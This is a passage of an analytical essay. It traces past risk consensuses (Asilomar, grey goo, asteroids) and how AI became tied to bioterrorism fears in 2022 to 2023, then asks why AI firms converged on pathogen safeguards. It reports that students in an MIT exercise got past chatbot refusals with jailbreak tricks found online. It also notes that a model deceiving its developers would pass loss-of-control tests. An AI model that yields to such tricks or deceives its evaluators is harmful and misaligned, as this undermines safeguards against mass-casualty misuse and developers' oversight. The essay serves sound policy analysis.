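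The organisers chose the participants. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155, including 21 journalists. Most of the scientists did recombinant DNA experiments, planned to, or knew about the hazards. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter urging that the public take part in the decision, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement.

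The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* cites how little evidence the participants had as the reason for caution. They proposed sorting experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matching each level with a degree of containment. Containment could be physical, such as filtered air and restricted access, or biological, using weakened organisms that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were to wait because no existing laboratory was safe enough. The participants called all these ratings provisional. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge grew, and they proposed annual workshops to reconsider it.

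The precautions did not require a large budget. They involved a pause of about seven months, special laboratories that were scarce at first, and considerable irritation among researchers whose work was placed in a high category. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting closed, issued full guidelines in 1976, and substantially relaxed them from the end of 1978.

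Most later assessments concluded that the fears were too great. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the biologists who had seen no risk were right, since nobody had documented a hazard to public health after millions of experiments. Both had organised the conference, so they had no obvious reason to play down the concerns behind it. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the concerns about monstrous microbes "greatly overstated". Containment can't explain much of the safe record, because most of the experiments took place after the rules had loosened, and by 1995 good high schools were teaching the technique.

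The organisers also kept biological warfare off the agenda. David Baltimore, a virologist on the committee, opened the meeting by saying that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the conference was not designed to deal with that. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that one working group asked for a statement that an international treaty should ban engineering microbes for military use, and that the committee left it out. When participants objected in the last session, Baltimore explained that the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg proposed a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done even with the best containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

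The Soviet Union had already secretly begun to apply recombinant DNA to weapons, a danger the organisers excluded from that week's discussions.

In their defence, biological weapons were dealt with separately, under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, which bans such weapons, took effect a month after the conference, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered the new techniques. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a member. A paragraph from the biologists in California would hardly have stopped that programme if the treaty didn't. Cobb claims only that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, would have brought useful knowledge of the threat had he been there.

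The Asilomar conference also gave little attention to the wider ethics of genetic engineering. Lawyers spoke on liability and public policy one evening, but the organisers set aside the prospect of altering human beings, which concerned much of the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, recounts that *The New York Times* linked the research in 1975 to fantasies of breeding "armies of obedient slaves". Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate, since time was short and the applications were speculative. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a Genetic Literacy Project page carrying an essay by one of the few non-scientists at the meeting, gives them some support. Twenty-five years after the conference, the essay's author brought many of the original leaders back to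 Asilomar with historians, ethicists and officials. They agreed that the conference, which had reached agreement in under four days, had succeeded only because its organisers had confined it to safety.

### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The book raised the possibility that an unstoppable machine could copy itself out of whatever matter it found and turn the living world into a mass of such machines, or "grey goo". The idea reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy urged scientists to abandon some lines of research because a single mistake with self-copying technologies could do unlimited damage.

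In 2003, remarks by Prince Charles led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into goo, according to a scientist writing in Physics World. That June, the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

Journalists, campaigners and a few technologists converged on grey goo, but experts never did. Many participants in a workshop for the British study thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some of them were more worried about nanoparticles, which are so small that they may behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. Unlike nanorobots, nanoparticles existed, and factory workers were handling them.

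Drexler revised the scenario in June 2004 in a paper with Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher. They argued that a factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed inside it, could make products more simply and efficiently than a swarm of free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard work of designing a replicator. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) and said that such manufacturing could be "inherently safe". A week later, Drexler complained about the coverage in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). One newspaper had reported that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that people might use it to make powerful weapons.

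According to The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004), the British study, published in July, called for restricting "free" nanoparticles until scientists knew more. It also called for treating nanoparticles and nanotubes (tiny cylinders, usually of carbon) as new chemicals, which would mean rigorous safety tests. The concern was reasonable. In 2008 the toxicologist Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice like that caused by asbestos.

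Drexler called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" that had diverted attention from more pressing issues. He meant what governments and companies might deliberately do with advanced nanotechnology, particularly in competition with one another. His remark is sometimes read as saying that goo diverted attention from toxic dust, but he was not writing about dust. British trade unions did worry about dust, and they blamed the pursuit of profit for its neglect. "The dollar signs have blotted out the warnings signs," their spokesman said in *UK Report* (2004), a news release by the ETC Group, a campaign group.

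The scare may even have helped, as the order of events suggests: headlines about grey goo were followed by an official inquiry and then by proposals for regulating nanoparticles. The inquiry might have happened anyway, but it is hard to argue that the fear suppressed concern about nanoparticles when the study that followed prompted people to take them seriously. No government spent much on grey goo either, so there was little money to divert. There is better support for the complaint that the scenario harmed discussion of Drexler's own subject, because researchers who wanted to avoid being associated with it denied that molecular machines were possible at all.

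Drexler regretted the name "grey goo" but not raising the danger, since he thought it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. He wrote that fewer people would have noticed if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

### Asteroids

Asteroid impact was at first hard to take seriously because it sounds like the plot of a film. Then in 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues published evidence that an impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark scars about as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Astronomers chose that size because an asteroid about that large could damage the climate and harvests worldwide.

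The target replaced a vague fear with a question astronomers could answer. Once they have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path for about a century ahead and say whether it will hit Earth in that time. This removes most of the uncertainty about catalogued asteroids, so the remaining danger comes mainly from those nobody has found.

Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids are missing from their catalogue. If a telescope finds 100 large asteroids without using the catalogue, and 90 of them are already in it, the catalogue is roughly 90 per cent complete. The true figure is somewhat lower, because asteroids that are easy to spot are likely to be found by both searches, and astronomers correct for this. In 2011, a few years after the deadline, a team led by Amy Mainzer used an infrared space telescope to estimate that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids of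 this size, of which 911, or 93 per cent, were already known. None of those found was on course to hit the Earth within the century.

Scientists also reconsidered which sizes of object to look for. In 2003 a NASA team reported that, with most of the large objects accounted for, smaller ones would make up much of the remaining risk. Congress responded in 2005 by setting NASA a target of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By then NASA had found well under half of them. In 2013 an asteroid that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. It was about 20 metres across, far below either threshold.

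The programme was cheap, with a budget of $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, according to NASA's inspector general. Critics could still ask whether the money was well spent. The US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that impacts kill an average of 91 people a year, and almost all of that average comes from very rare disasters. Carl Sagan and a fellow astronomer, Steven Ostro, warned in 1994 that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Supporters of the survey could reply to both objections that finding the objects costs little, commits nobody to building anything, and will show whether there is anything to deflect.

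### Measuring progress and reviewing the scope

The asteroid search is the clearest success of the four, apparently because its results could have eased the fear as easily as confirmed it. Asilomar led to a similar test, though not a numerical one. Researchers went on experimenting under strict rules, the feared organisms did not appear, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Biodefence had no such test in its first years. A bad performance in an exercise was a reason to spend more, and a good one would have been a sign that the spending was working, but neither could have shown Congress that terrorists were less able than it feared. The risk of grey goo could not be measured either. That fear faded because the idea's own inventor found that nobody would need to build the self-replicating machines it depended on.

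People can make steady progress on too narrow a question, so measurement alone would not have been enough. After Asilomar, the NIH repeatedly reassessed the risk of each experiment, but the process that the biologists had set up still excluded weapons. The asteroid programme, by contrast, expanded to include smaller objects within seven years. The British government asked two academies to examine the whole field of nanotechnology, and in about a year they had moved the discussion from imaginary robots to real particles.

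Four cases can suggest this pattern but cannot establish it. They are famous episodes rather than a representative sample, and experts may have agreed on other threats with good results that nobody wrote about. Grey goo hardly counts as a convergence of experts. The asteroid case also differs from bioterrorism because asteroids move predictably, while attackers can hide and adapt to defences. The asteroid search may have gone well because the problem was easy, which may also explain why it had a measurable target. Judging biodefence in hindsight is also unfair, since deterrence or luck could explain the years without a major attack as well as exaggeration of the threat can.

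A biodefence planner could object that a preference for measurable dangers would lead the country to spend heavily on asteroids and leave it open to anyone who plots in secret. That is a good objection to demanding a count of terrorists, but a weaker one to easier checks that the planners of 2001 could have used. They could have published the assumptions behind an exercise before running it, asked forecasters for probabilities with dates attached, or paid people outside the field to compare the threat with other threats.

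## How AI became linked to engineered pathogens, 2022 to 2023

AI entered the long-running debate about bioterrorism in 2022. Between March of that year and November 2023, the idea that AI could help someone start a pandemic spread from a few specialists to the White House, the US Senate and the British prime minister. Over the same period, concern shifted from drug-design software and nerve agents to chatbots and viruses, but many writers called both threats "bioweapons".

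### From nerve agents to viruses

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, then set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000, including a notorious nerve agent and other known chemical weapons. It rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than that nerve agent.

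These molecules were only predictions. Urbina and Ekins decided not to test any of them and did not check whether a chemist could make them. They published a commentary with two colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and briefed the White House science office. Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the commentary came out during a war waged by a country known for using chemical weapons, and that it would probably have attracted less attention at another time.

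The demonstration concerned chemicals, which do not multiply or spread from person to person as a virus does. Some readers overlooked this difference from the start. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) said the algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". Urbina and his colleagues had added to the confusion by writing of "biochemical weapons".

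In September 2022, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was presenting a report on technology and national security to journalists when one of them asked whether people might lose control of AI. According to the transcript, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), Schmidt dismissed that worry as the plot of the *Terminator* films. He said the biggest issue would be AI's "use in biological conflict", which people did not talk about much, followed by cyberattacks and then misinformation. When the journalist asked for more, he said that AI would generate "new chemistry which can generate new viruses". He offered no evidence and added only that he knew the concern was real. He had joined a congressional commission on the subject, but it had not yet met.

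The Washington Times (2022) reported the same day that Schmidt feared AI would empower "America's enemies", although he had spoken only of "bad actors". The transcriber could not make out the word he used after "very near term"; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bioweapons Designed by AI* gives it as "concern" and put the phrase in the headline. More importantly, the remark was later used in a different debate. Fourteen months later, the Belfer Center's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a policy brief by two Harvard researchers, opened with the remark, taken from The Washington Times. By then the debate was mostly about chatbots that explain existing science to beginners, whereas Schmidt had spoken before ChatGPT came out, about new agents designed from biological databases.

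### Two demonstrations from one biologist

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the worry shifted from drug-design software that might help a specialist invent something to chatbots that might teach a beginner what specialists already knew. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already published a paper earlier that year on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics.

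In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box onto the White House grounds. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) appears to describe the same box. Esvelt had asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and given them to a colleague to take to a White House meeting on biological risks.

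The box showed that an expert could get accurate instructions from a chatbot and then obtain the parts. It did not show that a beginner could have done the same, because Esvelt knew what to ask and could tell good answers from bad ones. It also did not show that ChatGPT had told him anything he could not have looked up, but the officials in the room were still unlikely to forget the box.

Two months later, Esvelt and four co-authors reported a classroom exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, described in general terms how scientists make them, and suggested where to look for materials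 and outside help. Some chatbots refused some questions, but two groups got around the refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third met no refusals.

In the abstract, Soice and colleagues conclude that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they did not think anyone had yet identified a suitable virus within a beginner's reach. They also write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", which they blame mainly on gaps in public knowledge about viruses rather than on the chatbots. They describe the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise", and warn that it was not a rigorous experiment, only in the methods section at the end.

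The exercise had no control group working without chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody could tell how much of what a group found depended on the chatbot. Unlike most beginners, the students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject and that their safeguards were easy to get round, but it could not establish uplift.

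In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew these separate worries together. He began with Urbina's toxic molecules and reasoned that AI might also help with biological agents, which could be worse because they can spread. Chatbots might let more people do what specialists already could. Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, might let specialists make something worse than anything in nature. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recall this division as the field's starting point, with chatbots expected to "raise the floor" and specialised tools to "raise the ceiling".

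Sandbrink handles the evidence more carefully than most. He calls the risks "still largely speculative", notes that the MIT exercise had no comparison group, and asks for studies that would measure what AI adds beyond the internet. On tacit knowledge, he argues that a chatbot cannot teach the feel of handling equipment but might supply the unwritten adjustments to a procedure that a colleague would mention. His main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief scientist had apparently misunderstood a basic point. ChatGPT readily explained that point when Sandbrink asked in June 2023, although he concedes that the sect also failed for other reasons.

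### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

Anthropic had its own evidence but did not release the data. It hired Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's firm, to spend more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its chatbot, according to *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023). In July 2023 the company reported in a blog post that its models sometimes produced expert-level knowledge. It thought that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and described the effect as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

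Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the finding at a Senate hearing the same month. He said AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued in a straight line, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. This, he said, "could greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large attack. The blogger 1a3orn (2023) quotes the testimony in *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of the evidence on AI and bioterrorism.

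Amodei's forecast included a condition about safeguards, which other writers often left out. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI "would" widen the range of attackers within two to three years. It omits the condition and the finding that existing systems were unreliable. The Belfer Center brief also omits the condition, but it still presents the outcome as only a possibility. The CNAS report quotes the warning in order to examine whether it was true, and judges that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal.

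Politicians took up the subject in the autumn. In September Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked on national security in the Biden White House, told a Senate subcommittee that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls", meaning attempts by non-state groups to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. His claim was not about AI, and outsiders could not check it. The same month Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reportedly feared that only a "small window" remained before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do.

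In a speech in London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered biological risks. The first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park on the day of her speech, with biological risk among its topics (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*). CNAS later quoted Harris as saying that such weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", words she had also applied to AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the same speech she argued that everyday harms, such as someone losing their health care because of a faulty algorithm, deserved action too.

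The Belfer Center brief came out five days later. Its opening paragraph mentions Schmidt, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the executive order in turn, and a reader could easily mistake these for four confirmations of one danger. Urbina had shown that software could propose toxic chemicals. Schmidt feared newly designed viruses, Esvelt feared beginners who would copy known ones, and Amodei was extrapolating from chatbots' answers to expert questions. Each claim needs its own evidence, since showing that software can propose a molecule does not show whether a student could grow a virus.

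The brief includes caveats after its first paragraph. It correctly describes Urbina's result as chemical and says it was unclear whether chatbots offered much beyond the internet.

### The people and the money

Several of these people worked together, and several shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which was a large supporter of research on both pandemics and AI. Open Philanthropy mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and pays particular attention to threats to human survival.

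Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) described how far this support reached. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He had earlier founded a Georgetown University technology policy centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, and had then overseen technology and national security policy at the White House, where Alstott also worked. In September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

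Anthropic had other ties to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz was an early investor, an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on the company's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also helped create the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators who were working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, who worked on AI or biosecurity.

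Critics cited by Politico thought this network was steering Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared it to the influence network Schmidt had built in Washington. He also feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then stop paying attention.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that its funders or grantees were after money "misguided", and said many grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. RAND said it did not allow funders to influence its findings, and that analysts could study catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs or send them to particular offices. This appears to conflict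 with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also wrote that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

Politico's reporting shows who had access and gives good reason to want disclosure. But most of it is about AI catastrophe in general, and it contains no evidence that the funder chose pathogens over other dangers or told anyone what to find.

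The overlap was greater among the people who did the testing. Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for Cohere, the company that objects to the priority given to biological risk, compared four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Gryphon took part in three of them, for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. The fourth was the MIT exercise, led by the biologist who had filled Casagrande's test tubes. Casagrande told a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) that Gryphon had been working with the developers of leading models since February 2023. So he was already advising AI companies when he briefed the White House that April. His firm probed their models, designed tests, ran experiments and helped write their biosecurity policies.

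There may have been few alternatives to Gryphon, since not many firms know how to study biological weapons safely. Its involvement also did not guarantee an alarming result. The RAND and OpenAI studies, which did compare chatbots with the internet, found that chatbots gave no statistically significant help. But the four studies a lawmaker could have counted came from only two closely connected groups.

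### Early dissent

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, objected from the start. She told Scientific American in 2022 that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice, and that regulation could be premature. The computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons in *A different shade of grey*, on the grounds that the world already has enough of them. The underlying argument is that a longer list of poisons does not help attackers who already know of more than they can make.

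By November 2023 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was making a fuller case to Matsakis, a journalist at the news site Semafor. She argued that a weapon has to survive production, storage and release, and that each stage needs different specialists who learn their skills in a laboratory. She said people who forecast the effects of a new technology imagine smooth progress and forget the difficulties its users face. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of new strains of even the COVID-19 virus, which they had studied intensely. Matsakis found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such arguments. Casagrande replied that the models were developing extremely fast and were already much better at science than he had expected.

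The most detailed challenge came from 1a3orn, who examined a paper on open-source AI from GovAI, the governance research centre. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release in a form that anyone can download and alter, partly because of the danger of biological weapons. 1a3orn looked up every source it cited on that danger. To support the argument, a source would have to show that a model provides information people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that the lack of this information is what holds attackers back.

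None of them did. GovAI's paper cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the only relevant passage 1a3orn could find was about compounds already "publicly available online". Anthropic had published conclusions without data. Sandbrink had called the risks speculative. The remaining source was the MIT exercise, which GovAI's paper cited twice and which two of its other sources, including Sandbrink's paper, also drew on. An overview of AI catastrophes by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had also cited the exercise for the claim that chatbots can provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens, although Soice and colleagues had written that their students did not have time to ask for such instructions.

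Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in this chain, and 1a3orn offered two possible explanations. The first was that it had funded honest research that lacked a comparison group by oversight, and policy writers had then exaggerated the results. The second was that it had wanted, and paid for, science just good enough to cite in a footnote when arguing for a ban on open-source models.

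The comments on *Propaganda or Science* include some good replies. GovAI's paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky, so evidence about those models could not refute it. 1a3orn admitted giving this too little attention. An employee of SecureBio, the non-profit to which Esvelt belonged, explained that biosecurity researchers often hold back their strongest evidence because it would help attackers. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants new laws on the basis of secret evidence has to be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they do publish.

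Esvelt's group had released a second study in October 2023, on a downloadable model, and again had not included people who used only the internet. One of the study's authors accepted in the same discussion that it did not show existing open models made bioterrorism significantly more likely, but maintained that future ones could.

The critique also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*. One reader thought the charge against Open Philanthropy was too serious to ignore. Another could not understand why people were downvoting the post.

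### An amplified signal or an early warning

One reading of these events is that a small network amplified weak evidence, and the public record up to November 2023 gives that reading a good deal of support. Citations led back to a few documents by a few people, many of whom shared a funder. Esvelt's group left out the same comparison twice. 1a3orn could find no mention on AI safety researchers' forums of an Oxford researcher's paper arguing that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than learning how to make one.

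The other reading is that people who already studied pandemics noticed a real change first. They were the people most likely to ask a new chatbot about viruses, and those who wanted to pursue the answers had an obvious funder, so the same names and grants would appear even if the danger was real. Esvelt had also put his fear in writing before ChatGPT existed, so the alarm of 2023 cannot have caused it. But he was not a neutral tester, because he already believed what the exercise was meant to test. Casagrande's judgement carries more weight than Esvelt's in that the models had surprised him, but AI companies were paying his firm, which is a reason to discount it.

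The results that followed count against 1a3orn's harsher explanation, that the network existed to produce citations for one side. Within a year of receiving millions from Open Philanthropy, RAND found that chatbots gave no significant help. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Oxford institute whose researcher thought knowledge was not the main obstacle. In January 2024, the congressional commission that Schmidt had mentioned concluded that language models did not, at that time, significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon.

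The milder explanation, honest concern followed by weak experiments and careless citation, fits the evidence best. It also allows for a real change in what AI could do. The warnings of 2023 were mostly about future models, and the doubts that led Anthropic to strengthen its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 arose within the period Amodei had forecast. But senators and summit delegates had no good way to judge that forecast when they heard it. Gryphon's 150 hours of testing would have been the most useful evidence, but Anthropic declined to discuss the findings when Matsakis asked.

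## Why pathogens were easier to agree on than other AI threats

In 2023 the published evidence on chatbots and pathogens was weak, but so was the evidence on most other catastrophes that AI might cause. Companies and governments still agreed more widely on pathogens than on loss of control or manipulation, partly because a pandemic could kill so many people. The danger is also easy to describe, easy to start testing for, and possible to guard against without changing much else about a chatbot. Those advantages would make agreement easier even if some other danger were worse.

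### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studies how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He imagines a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will think of it too. Such a place is a focal point, an option people converge on without bargaining because each expects the others to pick it. Schelling tried similar puzzles on an informal sample of people in Connecticut. When told to meet a stranger in New York City, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

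A focal point has to stand out, and it helps if it is unique. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

The obvious choice may not be the best one. Without a radio, two parachutists who land close together may both walk a long way to the only house on the map instead of meeting halfway. Schelling also found that people often accept a focal point that favours the other side, because failing to coordinate would be worse for them.

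Schelling thought the same principle explained much open bargaining too, so it could apply to AI companies even though they can talk to one another. These companies also have a reason to care what their rivals choose, since a company that guards against a danger everyone else ignores pays for it alone. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts the cost of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and worries that competitors could save money by dropping theirs.

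The companies also chose in a hurry. Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy chief executive who is married to Anthropic's president, observes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that the early frameworks set thresholds without explaining how they were chosen. He defends this on the grounds that thorough research could have taken years. People who must choose quickly and want others to make the same choice have good reason to take the obvious option. That the companies did so is an inference from their circumstances, because they left no public account of their reasoning.

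### What made the scenario stand out

A virus keeps multiplying after the attack is over, while poison gas harms only the people it reaches. Karnofsky compares the trillions of dollars in output that the world lost to COVID-19 with the roughly $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a notorious 2017 cyberattack. Loss of control over AI might do more damage than any of these, but there is no past disaster from which to estimate its cost. Karnofsky also finds the cost of a manipulated election hard to quantify.

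The pathogen scenario also lets the developer, its customers and every government be on the same side, because the person to blame is a stranger who abuses the product. Amodei argues that the ability to cause a plague and the wish to do so seldom occur in the same person, since a trained virologist usually has a career and a stable life to lose. A chatbot could give the virologist's skill to a "disturbed loner". In a loss-of-control scenario the product itself causes the harm, and in a manipulation scenario those responsible may include advertisers and political campaigns, some of which are customers.

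Governments had already agreed to ban biological weapons. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI but makes an exception here, partly because of that precedent and partly because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A total ban is also simpler than a partial one. In a passage on the Second World War, Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* contrasts "no gas", which everyone understands, with "some gas", which raises questions of how much, where and against whom. "No help with biological weapons" is similarly simple. A chatbot's rules could not ban all persuasion, so any limit on manipulation raises the same kinds of questions as "some gas".

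A company that wanted advice on pathogens could call on biologists and biodefence specialists who had worked on the problem for decades. Hacking had its own experts too, but the study of AI systems that escape control was much younger, and people in the field disagreed about the basics. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from zero to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

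Biologists could also turn part of what they knew into written questions, which a model can answer in minutes. Karnofsky points out that these questions are useful mainly when a model does badly, because a model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous. Biology loses this advantage for harder tests, because no one can run the decisive experiment, in which amateurs try to make and release a weapon. In cybersecurity, by contrast, professional hackers can attack a company that has agreed to it and report the holes they found. Testing persuasion requires trials on human volunteers. Tests for loss of control have the further problem that a model trying to deceive its developers would have good reason to pass.

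Blocking help with pathogens also disrupts a developer's business less than guarding against other threats. Anthropic describes its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class" of information, and most customers never ask for any of it. Hacking is harder to block, because people looking for a flaw in a program often intend to fix it. Karnofsky thinks the best protection against AI persuasion may sometimes be to permit it widely, so that rule-breakers gain no special advantage. Preventing loss of control could require the most expensive precaution, delaying the developer's next model.

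The subject also appealed to both American parties. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered biological risks from AI, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan included investment in biosecurity, which Anthropic welcomed. Agreeing on a rule against political manipulation would be harder, because the politicians writing it persuade people as part of their own work.

On these eight features, five threats compare roughly as follows. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably move a step.

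| Feature | Pathogens | Chemical weapons | Hacking | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads by itself | Yes | No | Sometimes | Possibly | Partly |
| Culprit is an outsider | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Often not |
| Treaty and taboo | Strong | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| Ready-made experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Scattered |
| Written questions test it | Knowledge only | Knowledge only | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
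| Narrow enough to refuse | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Appeal across parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Weak |
| Compatible with sales | Yes, at a cost | Yes, at a cost | Partly | Least | Partly |

Chemical weapons match pathogens on everything except the first row, yet Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had given them less attention. The capacity to spread therefore seems to matter a good deal, and convenience cannot be the whole explanation. Neither can severity, because most of the frameworks leave out loss of control, which could in principle be as bad as a pandemic or worse but lacks nearly all the practical advantages.

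### Dread and probability neglect

Studies of how people perceive risk partly explain this. In the 1980s Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed, and found that two factors accounted for much of the variation. "Dread risk" combines a feeling of having no control with the potential for catastrophe and death. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. An engineered virus would clearly score high on both factors. So would losing control of an AI, so dread can help explain why pathogens overtook hacking but not why they overtook rogue AI.

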